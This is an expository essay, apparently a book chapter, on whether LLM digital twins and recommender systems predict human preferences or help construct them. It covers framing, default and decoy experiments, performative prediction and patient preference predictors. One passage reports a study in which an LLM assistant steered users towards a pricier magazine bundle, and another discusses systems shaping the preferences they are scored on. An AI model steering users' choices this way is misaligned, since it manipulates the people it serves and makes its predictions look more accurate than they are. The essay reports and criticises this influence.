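A researcher could look for Ted's kind of error by asking people what they want both during the supposed lapse and afterwards. A smoker who says with a cigarette in hand that he wants to quit has a standard that his smoking violates, and an algorithm could learn that standard. The guest with the mousse, however, might have given one answer at the table and another the next morning.

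In the mug experiment, owners and choosers could all see the mug, and neither group had a calculation to get wrong. Owning a mug seems a poor reason to value it so much more, but Infante and colleagues point out that we can't tell from this whether the owners' price is too high or the choosers' too low.

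## Whether current models predict the effects of framing and procedure

An algorithm that forecasts what mug owners will ask and what choosers will offer doesn't need to determine which price is the mistake, but it must predict how the question affects people as well as what they like. Knowing only Ana's tastes isn't enough to predict that she picks tariff A from a list but ends up with tariff B when B is the default.

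Most recent attempts use digital twins, which are language models given one person's past answers and told to reply as that person.

### Five hundred answers in a prompt

For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans four times. The first three surveys asked 500 questions about personality, values, reasoning and money. They included 16 classic experiments on biases in judgment and a shopping task with 40 products at random prices. To make a twin of each respondent, the researchers gave a model the text of that person's questions and answers, leaving out the experiments and the shopping task. They then asked the model the questions they had left out.

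In the fourth survey, at least two weeks later, people answered the left-out questions again, which measured their consistency. On a scale where 100 per cent is an exact match and 0 is the largest possible miss, the twins scored 71.7 per cent and people's second answers scored 81.7. Toubia and colleagues report the ratio of the two, 88 per cent. But random answers score 59.2, so the twins closed only about 56 per cent of the gap between random answers and people's second answers.

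Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share an article. The participants' twins, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answered the same questions.

| What the model knows | Accuracy | Correlation with the matching person |
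|---|---|---|
| The person's full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The accuracy score is lenient. If people's answers were spread evenly over a scale, a program that always gave the midpoint would score 0.75. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers have twins that gave higher answers, and the full record does improve it. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people of similar background who rate themselves 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographics might answer 3 and 3, and twins given full records might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, but only the second pair gets the order right.

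A correlation of about 0.20 is still weak, but the model may be only part of the reason. Peng and colleagues also trained a standard machine-learning program on the records and actual answers of up to 650 participants per question, and the correlation between its predictions and other people's answers stayed below 0.29. The twins did about as well as that program did when trained on 180 people's answers, although the model behind the twins was given no one's answer to the new question. So the records probably leave out much of what determines an answer, including whatever happens while the person is answering.

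### A third printer

Two of the 19 studies tested directly whether twins respond to the way a choice is set up. One changed the options on offer. Suppose Ana is choosing between a printer that costs $80 and scores 60 for quality and one that costs $120 and scores 80. A shop could add a printer that costs $130 and scores 75, which is more expensive and lower in quality than the $120 printer but higher in quality than the $80 one. Adding such a decoy tends to make people choose the option that beats it. This is called the attraction effect. The shop could instead add a $170 printer that scores 95. The $120 printer then becomes the middle option, and the resulting shift towards it is called the compromise effect.

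In the experiment, 501 people and their twins each made three imaginary purchases, one with two options, one with a decoy and one with an extreme option. The products were printers, televisions and telephone plans, described by price and quality. Peng and colleagues wrote all the descriptions for the study, so the model could not have read them before.

People showed the attraction effect, but the twins, if anything, chose the favoured option slightly less often when the decoy was present. Adding the extreme option produced no overall shift in people's choices, although those who took longer to choose did show the compromise effect. The twins shifted significantly away from the middle option. Peng and colleagues count both results as failures of the twins to reproduce known effects, but people overall did not show the compromise effect either, so the twins' mistake there was to shift in the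 opposite direction.

The twins also chose the favoured option far more often than people did overall, which may have left little room for a decoy to raise that option's share. Each twin matched its person's choice 58 per cent of the time with two options, 59 per cent with a decoy and 55 per cent with an extreme option. Random guessing among three options would be right 33 per cent of the time, but people have little reason to buy a decoy, so guessing between the other two would be right close to 50 per cent of the time.

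### Published results the people did not repeat

The other study was about defaults. Each of 600 people answered a question about organ donation and one about electricity suppliers. For each question, some had to opt in to donating or to green energy, and others had to opt out. The donation question used the exact words of a 2003 experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, in which far more people were donors when donating was the default. The electricity question came from a 2008 study, with the company names changed.

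The default raised people's uptake of green energy by about 25 percentage points, according to a reanalysis by Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026) in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*. The twins' uptake rose only slightly, which could be due to chance. For organ donation, the default had a larger effect on the twins than on people. Among people who had to opt out, 61 per cent were donors, about four points more than among those who had to opt in, and this difference could also be due to chance. Among twins who had to opt out, 88 per cent were donors. Since 71 per cent of all twins were donors and the two groups were about equal in size, the default raised the twins' figure by roughly 34 points.

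Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had read about the 2003 experiment, which many papers and textbooks describe. A language model that has learned that more people become donors when donation is the default can repeat that result when it recognises the question. If the people in a test behave as the published participants did, a model that recalls the result will score as well as one that predicts their behaviour. The two can be told apart only when people behave differently from the published participants, as they did here. The evidence is thin, though, because the green energy experiment had also been published, and new company names do little to disguise it.

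A third study fits the same explanation. In 2021, researchers reported that asking people to judge whether a headline is accurate makes them more inclined to share true political news than false news. Peng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,003 people and entertaining headlines, such as one about pink bananas. Judging accuracy made no detectable difference to what people would share, but it widened the gap in the twins' willingness to share true and false headlines by 0.6 points on a six-point scale, in line with the 2021 result.

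A twin's answers may shift in the right direction because the model itself is sensitive to the question. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested how cues about the setting of a choice affect 12 models. The cues moved the models' choices much as they move people's, but only a quarter of the combinations of model and cue showed the change in the weight given to the options' features that the theory of human choice predicts. Models also respond to the order of options. In an experiment by Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia, GPT-4 picked the first option listed 63 per cent of the time. Sometimes a twin reacts more than its person does. People who had written about something they were grateful for rated their gratitude 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who had described their morning routine, and the gap for twins was 1.3 points.

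### Right about the average, wrong about the person

On the older experiments in Twin-2K-500, the digital twins reproduced the effect of wording in the disease problem and the gap between buying and selling prices. In all, they matched six of the ten effects that people had shown in experiments comparing separate groups.

The twins' failures are more informative about construction. On the classic anchoring question of how many African countries belong to the United Nations, people's estimates followed the anchor as usual, but 98.8 per cent of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. A person who doesn't know the answer has to build an estimate from whatever is at hand, including the anchor, while the model already has the answer. The twins did follow the anchor on a second question, about the height of the tallest redwood. They were also more consistent than people in Allais's problems, where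 every twin took the less risky gamble in both versions, whereas people were split and their choices depended on the version.

An average can also be right while the individual predictions are useless. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, rebuilt 12 comparisons from this data set, four of which are in the table. Effect sizes are in standard deviations, and opposite signs mean that the twins moved in the opposite direction from people. The last column measures whether, among people who saw the same version of a question, those who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers.

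| Experiment | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Correlation within a version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.003 |
| Buying and selling prices | 1.682 | 1.351 | 0.072 |
| Anchoring | 0.925 | 0.119 | −0.008 |
| Sunk cost (spending more because one has already paid) | −0.620 | 0.908 | 0.000 |

For the disease problem, the twins predicted the shift caused by the wording fairly well, but gave no information about which people within each group would lean more towards the gamble. The median correlation across the 12 comparisons was 0.028. The highest was 0.260, in an experiment where the twins' average effect was close to zero and in the wrong direction.

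Newer models have only partly changed this picture. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, put the same questions to six models. Each reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 effects, and the most recent DeepSeek model, V4-Flash, reproduced the most. None of the three DeepSeek models showed the framing effect, although the older twins had. Overall accuracy was between 67.8 and 72.0 per cent, no better than in 2025. Arbour and colleagues reran the two default experiments with GPT-5.4, giving it each person's full record. Its predictions correlated with individual choices at 0.13 for organ donation and 0.37 for green energy. A simple regression on ten personality and attitude scores, trained on other participants' choices, reached 0.20 and 0.38.

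Twins do much better on some kinds of question. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 Germans from a long-running household survey covering topics such as work, family and spending. On 183 questions that the models had not seen answered, the best versions reached an accuracy of 78.8 per cent and a correlation of 0.59. These questions did not test whether changing the wording or procedure would change the answers. Twins may do better here than in the experiments because they are better at recovering stable facts and views than at predicting how a question affects someone. This comparison is only suggestive, though, because different people answered different questions.

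### Knowing how someone decides

Perhaps the twins need a better description of how each person makes decisions. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, tested this on 100 people from Twin-2K-500. They had a model condense each person's record into three profiles. The first covered background and beliefs, and the second covered how the person decides, including how much they enjoy hard thinking and how well they tolerate uncertainty. The third covered what the person values, including their budget and attitude to risk. Two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, then predicted the person's answers from different combinations of profiles.

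The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each profile added to the background alone, with nano's figure before mini's.

| Added profile | All questions | Bias experiments | Shopping task |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the person decides | 0.34 / 0.08 | 0.59 / −0.05 | 0.03 / 0.22 |
| What the person values | 1.19 / 1.46 | 0.26 / 0.10 | 2.42 / 3.20 |

Giving the models a profile of people's values helped them predict whether those people would buy a product at a given price. It made no detectable difference to their predictions in the bias experiments, which include framing and anchoring. The decision profile improved those predictions only for nano, by about half a point. Even the gains from the values profile depend on how the tasks are weighted, because the shopping task supplies a third of the scored answers. When Ye and colleagues gave all 17 tasks equal weight, most of the gains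 in overall accuracy were no longer distinguishable from chance.

This is not a strong test of whether a description of someone's decision-making could work. The instructions for writing the decision profile listed framing, anchoring and eight other effects that a person's record cannot reliably predict. They cited a 2008 study by Keith Stanovich and Richard West, which found that most such biases have little to do with cognitive ability. If that is right, a survey of personality and reasoning may not contain the information needed to predict these effects, and a better summary of the survey would not help. Records of how the same person had answered differently worded questions might help.

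### Training on the experiments themselves

Another approach is to train a model on what people did in experiments. The best-known example is Centaur (2025), a version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 trained further on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychological experiments. According to *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025), it predicted behaviour better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for each task.

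Centaur also does better on some tasks that were not part of its training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models with human behaviour in a larger collection of experiments called Psych-201. Centaur's training made its base model more human-like on new tasks, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. Ordinary post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant, consistently made models behave less like people. This matters for digital twins because most of them run on assistants.

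A gain averaged over many kinds of experiment does not show that Centaur would predict a framing effect in a problem nobody has tried, or that it can tell Ana from Ben. When Peng and colleagues used Centaur in place of GPT to run their twins, performance fell, perhaps because of the older base model or the format of their questions. Similarly, *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that general-purpose models did best at predicting individuals, while models trained on behavioural data did well at matching the spread of answers in a group. Further training in that study suggested that one model could do both.

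Pirolli objects that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour that leaves out cognition. That may not matter for forecasting, but a model of this kind has to treat a new way of asking a question as similar to some old one. A hybrid could use a formula from behavioural theory, such as contingent weighting, and learn the weights from data. It could then predict on theoretical grounds that, for example, asking people to fill in a missing price will favour the cheaper road safety programme, even without an experiment on that programme. It could still be wrong about how much a particular person's weights change.

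### Giving the same person both versions

The results so far cover how well twins predict a group's average answer to one version of a question and how well they predict an individual's answer. Twins sometimes get the average right, though at least some of that success may come from memory. They predict individual answers somewhat better than chance when tastes matter, as with green energy, but barely better than chance in most of the bias experiments. These results do not show whether anyone has a robust ranking, because the framing and default experiments gave each person only one version. Even the fourth survey in Twin-2K-500 repeated the version that people had seen before, which was the right way to measure consistency but cannot show whose answers depend on the wording.

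To show that a model predicts construction itself, researchers would have to give both versions to the same people. Suppose 100 people choose an electricity tariff twice, some weeks apart, once on an opt-in form and once on an opt-out form, and 25 of them follow the default both times. Two models might both predict that the opt-out form raises enrolment by 25 points, but one identifies the right 25 people while the other picks 25 at random and gets about six right. The two models would look equally good in an experiment that compares only group averages.

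In such a test, half of the people should see the opt-in form first, since an answer can influence later ones. Another group should get the same form twice, because some people change their answers even when the form stays the same, and no model can be expected to predict which people will. The researchers should write new questions and include situations in which a well-known effect is likely to be weak or absent, so that a model cannot succeed by repeating published findings. They should also compare the model with a simple rule that applies the average shift to everyone. It would also help to include pairs of bets and have each person both choose between them and price them, since Twin-2K-500 has no test of preference reversals.

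Stronger models than those in most of these studies have since appeared, and they may do better. If one of them passed this test and named Ana among the 25, it would have predicted, before she saw either form, that she has no robust ranking of the two tariffs.

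## When the prediction changes the preference

Researchers who tested digital twins did not show people their twins' answers, but streaming services and online shops often show customers their predictions. A viewer sees a predicted rating, watches the film and rates it, and the company uses that rating both to score the prediction and to make the next one. If the predicted rating affects the viewer's own rating, the prediction has helped to produce the rating it is scored against.

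### A sitcom with 1.5 stars or 4.5

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues ran three laboratory experiments to measure how a recommender system's predictions influence people's preferences. They published the results as *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* in the proceedings of the *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems* (Felfernig, Chen and Mandl, 2011). The journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, followed in 2013.

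In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a sitcom they had never seen and rated it from one to five stars. Most of them saw a number that the researchers had made up and presented as a recommender system's prediction of their rating. People who saw 4.5 before watching gave the episode 3.48 stars on average, and people who saw 1.5 gave it 2.78. Those who saw no number gave it 3.22.

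Other participants saw the number only after the episode, just before they rated it, and the gap was nearly as large (3.43 against 2.88). Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the number probably affects people as they form an answer, not as they watch. When the researchers described the system as an early test version with a tentative prediction, the gap shrank to a quarter of a star, small enough to be due to chance. People therefore seem to take the number as information about themselves. That may be why it changed their answers, while random numbers had little effect in most later experiments on prices.

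In the second experiment, a real algorithm predicted how 197 people would rate shows they had not seen. Some saw its actual prediction, and others saw a number 1.5 stars higher or lower. In the third, 61 people each rated 50 jokes and then saw 40 more with predicted ratings, most of which the researchers had raised or lowered by up to 1.5 stars.

| Experiment | Shift in rating per displayed star |
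|---|---|
| Sitcom, number shown before watching | 0.23 |
| Sitcom, number shown after watching | 0.18 |
| Sitcom, number described as tentative | 0.08 |
| Various shows, real algorithm | 0.17 |
| Jokes, real algorithm | 0.35 |

The figure for jokes comes from the researchers. The others are the gap between the high and low groups divided by three, the difference in stars between the numbers they saw. With jokes, the shift was roughly proportional to how far the researchers had altered the prediction, but individual correlations between alteration and shift varied widely, from −0.27 to 0.87.

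### Paying more for a song

The same group then asked whether displayed ratings affect what people will pay. Their account, reposted by Low (2018), describes three experiments in which 169 students named prices for songs. In the first, the students saw random ratings of one to five stars that they believed a system had based on their past preferences. The second used real predictions with errors added, and in the third the students had to listen to a sample before naming a price. The ratings affected the prices students named in all three experiments. The Carlson School of Management's *How Virtual Recommendations Shape Your Music Preferences* (2015) reports an effect of 10 to 15 per cent per star.

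The statistical appendix to *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* compares this with the effect of taste. In the first experiment, an extra star on the screen raised the price students were willing to pay by a little over half as much as an extra star in the algorithm's real prediction did. In the other two experiments, it raised the price by about a quarter as much. In the third, the effect did not detectably weaken as the students worked through the songs.

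*Songs of a Future Past* (Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli, 2020) found no such effect from star ratings, download counts or recommendations when participants bought songs with real money and could explore them at leisure. The two sets of results are hard to reconcile fully, since the students could listen to samples too. But a displayed rating probably has less influence when people take their time and know what they are buying.

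*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and two colleagues, compared several display designs. According to Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game*, graphics biased people's ratings less than numbers did, and the bias was stronger when people rated on the same kind of display they had seen. Bockstedt attributes this to scale compatibility, which also contributes to preference reversals.

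Moving towards a prediction is sometimes reasonable. In a field experiment on the film site MovieLens, *The Economics of Recommender Systems* found that recommendations changed people's beliefs about films they had not seen and made them less uncertain, which affected what they watched. If an algorithm can partly predict Ana's taste, it would be sensible for her to use its prediction when choosing a film. She has less reason to let the predicted rating change her own rating of a film she has just watched.

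### How much error a displayed prediction hides

A small model shows what this does to a test of accuracy. Let r be the rating a person would give without seeing a prediction, d the displayed prediction, and k the fraction of the way that the person moves from r towards d. Then

rating given = r + k(d − r)

apparent error = d − rating given = (1 − k)(d − r)

Suppose Ana would give a film 3 stars on her own, but she sees a predicted rating of 5 and moves her rating a fraction k of the way toward it. If k is 0.4, she gives the film 3.8, and a prediction that was off by 2 stars appears to be off by 1.2. If k is 0.9, it appears to be off by 0.2. If k is 1, she repeats whatever prediction she sees. A prediction of 5 then looks perfect, but a prediction of 1 would have too, so a perfect score is no evidence that she had a preference for the algorithm to predict.

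In the rating experiments, k was mostly between about 0.2 and 0.35. At those values, a 2-star error looks like an error of 1.3 to 1.6 stars.

The model fits the joke data only moderately well. When people saw no prediction, their ratings typically differed from the algorithm's prediction by about 1.07 stars. When they saw the unaltered prediction, the difference was about 0.99, whereas the model with k at 0.35 implies about 0.70. In the experiment with various shows, the difference did not fall at all. One likely reason is that part of the gap comes from chance in how people answer, which seeing a prediction doesn't remove. The pull therefore seems to hide large, consistent errors better than random ones.

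Even so, a fall from 1.07 to 0.99 is worth having if one is competing on accuracy. When the researchers compared six methods of predicting song ratings, the crudest typically missed by 0.89 stars and the best by 0.78, an improvement of 13 per cent. Displaying the predictions for jokes improved apparent accuracy by about 7 per cent without any improvement to the algorithm. (The comparison is rough, partly because the jokes without a number came last.)

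### Predictions that confirm themselves

Computer scientists call a prediction performative when acting on it or publishing it changes the outcome it predicts. The term comes from a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, who also define a stable point. A predictor is at a stable point if it is the best predictor of the data that arise from its own use, so retraining it on those data would leave it unchanged.

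In the model of ratings, suppose many viewers would each give a film 3 stars unprompted. A company shows them all the same prediction, then replaces it with their average rating. If k is 0.4 and the first prediction is 5, the viewers give 3.8. New viewers see 3.8 and give 3.32, and the next group gives 3.13. The predictions approach 3, which is the only stable point as long as k is below 1. If k is 1, every number is a stable point.

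So retraining can correct the error, but only under assumptions that often fail. One is that viewers' tastes don't change. Suppose the same viewers come back, and the 3.8 they gave has become their real opinion. The company displays 3.8, they agree, and the prediction stays there. If the company had started with 1 star, the same viewers would have settled at 2.2. Both numbers are stable, and the company's first guess determines which one it reaches, as in coherent arbitrariness. People do sometimes keep an opinion they acquired this way, as those who argued for altered political answers did.

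The correction also requires that people keep rating the film. If the first prediction is 1 star, few people will watch it, and a wrong prediction can last because there are almost no new ratings to correct it. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated systems that learn from users who have already seen their recommendations. In these simulations, users' behaviour became more alike and the recommendations became less useful to them.

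Defaults can produce the same result without any displayed number. In Sunstein's example, Mary is content with whichever health plan is her default. If an algorithm predicts that she prefers Bronze and her employer therefore makes Bronze the default, she keeps it. If it predicts Gold and her employer makes Gold the default, she keeps that. Her choice would confirm either prediction, so her employer would record it as correct.

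### An assistant that enlarged the decoy effect

Language model assistants can influence a choice by recommending an option. In August 2025 the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that studies behaviour and policy, tested this on 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States for *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). Some participants answered a series of questions alone, and some could consult an assistant running on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5. Others had to send the assistant at least one message before answering. A final group had to do the same, but their assistant asked questions to make them reflect instead of giving answers.

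In one question, participants could choose a magazine subscription that was online only for $59 or print and online for $125. Half of them also saw a decoy, print only for $125. Among people without an assistant, the decoy lowered the share who chose the $59 option by about 10 percentage points, but it did not make the $125 bundle more popular, so the usual attraction effect did not appear. Among people who had to consult the assistant, the decoy lowered the share who chose the $59 option by about 30 points, from roughly 85 to 55 per cent.

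BIT looked for the cause in its own trials of the assistant. Without the decoy, the assistant could describe the bundle's price as a trick to influence buyers, which pushed people towards the cheap option. With the decoy, it could identify the decoy and warn that it pushes people towards the bundle, then recommend the bundle as the most logical choice. In both versions people's choices moved in the direction of the advice, so the advice, scored as a prediction, would have been more accurate than if nobody had read it.

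The assistant helped more on a factual question. Participants said whether the number of babies born in the United States each day is above or below a given figure, either 100 or 50,000, and then estimated the number, which is about 9,900. BIT told them that the given figure was random. The higher figure raised the median estimate by about 24,000 without an assistant, but by only about 2,000 with the compulsory assistant. The assistant also reduced the effect of money already spent on a meeting room, from 29 percentage points to 16. The births question has a right answer, and there is at least a clear reason to ignore the money spent on the room. The magazine choice has neither, because the right option depends on how much someone wants a print edition.

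The assistant that prompted reflection by asking questions also changed moral judgments. Most people approve of switching a runaway train onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five, but few approve of pushing a man off a bridge to stop the train. The gap in approval was about 71 points without an assistant and about 56 with this one. BIT suggests that the assistant led people to consider what the two cases have in common. Their answers became more consistent, but that doesn't show that reflection uncovered a view they already had.

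The effects on choices did not carry over to new questions. Later in the same session, everyone answered a new decoy question about gym classes and a new question about a cinema ticket already paid for, both without help, and BIT found no significant differences between the groups. This tests whether people had learned a way of reasoning, so it does not show whether someone whom the assistant had talked into the bundle would still want it the following week. Completion rates also differed, with 94 per cent finishing the survey in the group without an assistant but only 70 and 65 per cent in the two groups that had to use one. On worst-case assumptions about those who left, several of the effects could shrink a lot or reverse.

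### Archaeologists and architects

If systems help to form the preferences they predict, one response is to judge them by how they do so. In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran propose this for AI systems in general. They model a person's preferences as something that changes as the person uses a system, and they suggest five limits on the changes that a system may cause:

- It should not set a person's immediate wants, goals and deeper values against one another.
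- The person should endorse the course of events on looking back.
- Preferences should not move too far or too fast compared with a baseline.
- The system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs on which preferences rest.
- The less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The third limit requires the distance between the preferences people have with the system and those they would have had under the baseline, added up over time, to stay below a budget. In the film example, viewers who would have given 3 stars gave 3.8, so the system used up 0.8 stars of its budget on that film. An accuracy score would have counted the same shift in the system's favour.

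The second limit is vulnerable to self-confirming predictions, because a person who looks back judges with the preferences they have by then, and the system may have changed those. Mary would endorse whichever health plan she was put on. The limit on influence is meant to stop a system from winning approval by changing people a great deal, but someone has to choose the baseline it requires. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline for some purposes and a human tutor for education. They concede that minimal intervention is a poor baseline for a person whose preferences come from addiction, and that nobody can say which changes are improvements without making a value judgment.

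This gives designers a say over what people come to want. A company that sets the baseline, the budget and the measure of distance could approve whatever influence suits it, much as Ana's supplier could give every customer a preference by accepting only its own form. The usual defence is that designers already have this influence. *Constructive Alignment* cites an experiment in which changing the Facebook feeds of 689,003 people shifted the emotions they expressed. If influence is unavoidable, stating the limits at least lets other people inspect and dispute them.

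That is a good argument for measuring and capping influence, but a weaker one for steering it. Capping how far preferences move requires no judgment about where they should end up, apart from the choice of baseline, but making someone's preferences consistent with one another does. Kanwal and Tran give the example of a person who works to support a family and finds that the work is harming family life. Kanwal and Tran would revise the goal of earning more to fit the commitment to the family, but the person could also become consistent by caring less about the family.

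Some attempts to avoid such judgments can leave the system doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues, whose work Kanwal and Tran build on, considered allowing a system to act only if the result is at least as good as inaction by every preference the person might come to have. Inaction always passes this test, and in practice it might often be the only option that does.

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic faced a smaller version of the problem when they asked survey designers to work as architects of people's values rather than as archaeologists. An archaeologist can be right or wrong about what lies in the ground, so an accuracy score is a fair measure of that work. An architect's house is judged by whether it is sound and suits the people who will live in it, since there was no earlier house for it to match. But a client commissions the architect, sees the plans and can reject them. A viewer who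 sees "4.5 stars" usually believes the number describes a taste they already have, and so has no reason to object. Companies that want to be judged as architects would have to tell people that they are building preferences.

### Hiding the number

An experiment can partly settle whether an algorithm has found a preference or helped to make one. A company can hide the prediction from a random group of viewers and compare their ratings with it. Suppose the algorithm predicts 5 stars, viewers who don't see the prediction give an average of 3, and viewers who do see it give an average of 3.8. The real error is then 2 stars, and seeing the prediction raised ratings by 0.8, so k is 0.8 divided by 2, or 0.4. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, call the influence of predictions on later ratings "preference pollution". They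 point out that companies routinely treat the polluted ratings as the truth when checking the predictions.

Small groups are enough to detect a large effect. Ratings of one item vary by about one star between people, so about 25 viewers in each group would usually be enough to detect a shift of 0.8 stars. Detecting a shift of 0.1 stars would take about 1,600 in each.

Hiding the predicted rating solves only part of the problem, because people mostly rate what a system has already led them to watch. Statisticians can correct for this by giving more weight to ratings that were unlikely to be made. If viewers like Ana had a one in ten chance of rating a certain film, each such rating counts ten times. The weights don't correct for how seeing a prediction influences the rating, so a company also needs to hide its predictions. Years of recommendations may have shaped long-standing users' tastes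 even if they see no prediction today, so new users would make a better comparison group.

An assistant can be tested the same way, by asking people what they would choose before showing them its advice. A different group should get the advice without answering first.

If viewers who weren't shown the predicted rating still give ratings that match it, the match wasn't caused by seeing the prediction. To find out whether the same viewers would also rank the film that way when choosing among films, the company would have to hide the prediction while they choose, too.

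## Predicting choices for patients who can no longer be asked

Doctors can't check a prediction about an unconscious patient against the patient's own answer. A streaming company, by contrast, can hide a prediction from some viewers and compare it with the ratings they give. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, who suffered severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.

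Between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when a key decision is due, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026). A relative usually then decides as the patient's surrogate. In many countries the surrogate should follow substituted judgment, which means making the decision the patient would have made. But in a review of studies that used hypothetical scenarios, surrogates misjudged their relatives' wishes in about a third of cases. Earp and colleagues are more critical, saying that surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best.

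### From a survey to a model of one patient

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical model, the patient preference predictor, to help surrogates. Researchers would ask many people about their age, religion, education, attitudes and experiences, and what treatment they would want in various medical scenarios. The model would estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would want. Doctors and families could use the estimate to inform their discussion, or as a default that a surrogate could reject. In the strongest version, they would follow it unless they had compelling reasons to think it conflicted with the patient's values.

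Critics objected that such a prediction ignores the patient's own reasons. *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions* (Sharadin, 2019) discusses Mr T, an 88-year-old black man who is dying of cancer and has no family. One of his doctors has read that black patients tend to want more treatment at the end of life, and wonders whether to conclude that Mr T would want a feeding tube.

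Earp and colleagues responded by proposing a personalised version, a large language model trained further on text by or about one patient, such as emails, medical records, answers to questions about hypothetical treatments, and the results of experiments in which the patient had to make trade-offs. Doctors could then question this digital twin, which would also predict how the patient wanted others to make the decision and how certain the patient was.

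Nobody appears to have used a predictor of either kind to decide a real patient's treatment. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first test of a machine-learning version, on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people. Three models predicted whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used demographic facts, another used data that a health record would probably contain, and the third used richer personal information. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6 per cent. How good this is depends on the share of participants who gave the more common answer, since a program could match that share by predicting the same answer for everyone.

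The personalised version is less advanced. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who proposed it, wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (April 2026) that they had not yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), Sim, Quek and colleagues had 15 people who could still speak for themselves train an AI agent to represent them in planning future care, and report that participants agreed with it 86.7 per cent of the time.

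### A form with the box already marked

An advance directive is a document in which people state, while they can still decide, what care they want if they lose that ability. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, showed that the design of the form affects what patients put in it. This complicates using directives as a standard for judging a predictor, although they seem an obvious one.

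The researchers recruited 132 outpatients aged 50 or over with incurable lung diseases and gave each a legally valid directive. Every form let patients ask for care that aimed to extend life or care that aimed to relieve pain and suffering, and accept or refuse five treatments, such as a feeding tube. One version had comfort care and refusal of the treatments already marked. Another had life extension and acceptance marked, and the standard version had no marks. Patients who disagreed with a marked option could cross it out and initial a different one. The table shows the choices on the 94 forms that the researchers analysed.

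| Patient's choice | Comfort care marked | Nothing marked | Life extension marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort care as the overall goal | 77% | 61% | 43% |
| No feeding tube | 54% | 45% | 26% |
| No resuscitation | 42% | 32% | 20% |

A researcher phoned 95 patients after they had returned their forms, explained that other patients had received different versions, read each patient's choices back and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Only two wanted to reconsider. One sent in a new form that changed only who would decide for him, and the other did not send one. Patients in all three groups were about equally satisfied. Halpern and colleagues conclude that many seriously ill patients have no deep-seated preferences about care at the end of life.

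The phone call is weaker evidence for this than it seems. By then, a patient's own completed form had become the default, and changing it meant filling in another, presumably with two new witnesses or a notary. People also tend to defend answers they believe they gave. Patients accepted their choices when called, but they might have chosen differently on another form. The standard form wasn't neutral either, because it listed comfort care first.

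Some patients clearly did have a preference. In the group whose form marked life extension, 43 per cent still chose comfort care. If the groups were alike and nobody would choose an option only when the other one was marked, the method that Goldin and Reck used for pension plans gives a rough breakdown. About 43 per cent of patients would choose comfort care on either form, 23 per cent would choose it on neither, and the other 34 per cent would choose whichever option was marked.

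Later trials found similar effects. In *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, 32.6 per cent of Chinese patients with advanced cancer chose comfort care when it was already marked on the form, compared with 16.3 per cent when it was not. *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020) reports an American trial that randomised 515 seriously ill patients at 20 clinics. Among the 264 who returned valid directives, 63.5 per cent chose comfort care when it was already marked, 49.5 per cent when nothing was marked, and 37.5 per cent when life extension was marked.

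The American researchers also followed the patients for a median of 18 months and found that the type of form made no detectable difference to where patients died, how often they entered hospital or intensive care, what their hospital care cost or how they rated their quality of life. Nearly half of the patients never returned a valid form, which would have diluted any effect. Still, the trial suggests that the care patients receive is a poor guide to what they wrote down. An algorithm trained on treatment records would partly learn hospital routine, which Halpern and colleagues say tends towards extending life.

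### Which answer the predictor should match

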